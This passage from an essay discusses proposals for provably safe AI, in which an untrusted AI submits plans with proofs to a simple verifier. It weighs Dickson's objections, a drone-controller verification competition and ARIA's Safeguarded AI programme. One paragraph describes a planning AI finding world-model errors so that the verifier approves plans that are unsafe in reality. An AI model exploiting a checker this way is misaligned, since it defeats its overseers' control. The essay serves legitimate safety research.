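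- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out entirely. In one version, an untrusted AI proposes a plan together with a proof, and a simple checker decides whether the plan may go ahead, so nobody has to understand how the AI works inside. The strongest argument for the proposal is that a capable system will meet situations its testers never tried, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

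Dickson (2024) gives the opposing case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs are about symbols, so they can be no better than the model that connects the symbols to the world. The most serious threats involve things like human biology, which nobody can model in enough detail to prove, for example, that a new DNA sequence is harmless. Nobody can measure the world's starting state precisely enough either. And a guarantee for a deployed machine would require continual physical inspection to confirm that the machine still matches the one in the proof.

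Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models to build bridges and aircraft, and that a model can be deliberately pessimistic. For example, if the specification allows a synthesis machine to print only sequences from an approved list, the model doesn't have to predict what a DNA sequence does. That restriction is a property of the machine's software, which is much easier to verify than a claim about biology. But the machine will then reject many harmless sequences, and people still have to decide which ones belong on the list.

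The 2026 competition included a small version of the problem in a set where the task is to prove that a neural network controls a quadrotor drone stably. The verifier needs a mathematical description of how the drone moves, so the designers trained a second network to approximate its motion. Two verifiers decided all 80 problems in the set, reporting proofs for 68 and counterexamples for 12. The proofs cover every state in the specified regions, but they apply to the second network's approximation of the drone. How well that approximation matches a real drone is an empirical question.

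A learned world model is usually accurate on the situations in its training data. But an AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find situations where the model is wrong, much as the Go adversary found positions that KataGo misjudged. The verifier would approve a plan that relies on such an error, because the plan is safe according to the model. A pessimistic model avoids this only if its margins are wide enough in every situation the planner can reach, which is another claim about every input.

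Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed a programme based on the proposal, called Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. The dispute is still open, and published verification results remain far from what the proposal needs. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, and the properties proved for it concern changes to the pixels of individual pictures. Dickson's objections are much weaker for compilers and other software, because people designed the environment and can describe it almost completely. Supporters of guarantees have not yet shown a world model of biology or human behaviour that is accurate enough for a proof about the model to establish what will happen.
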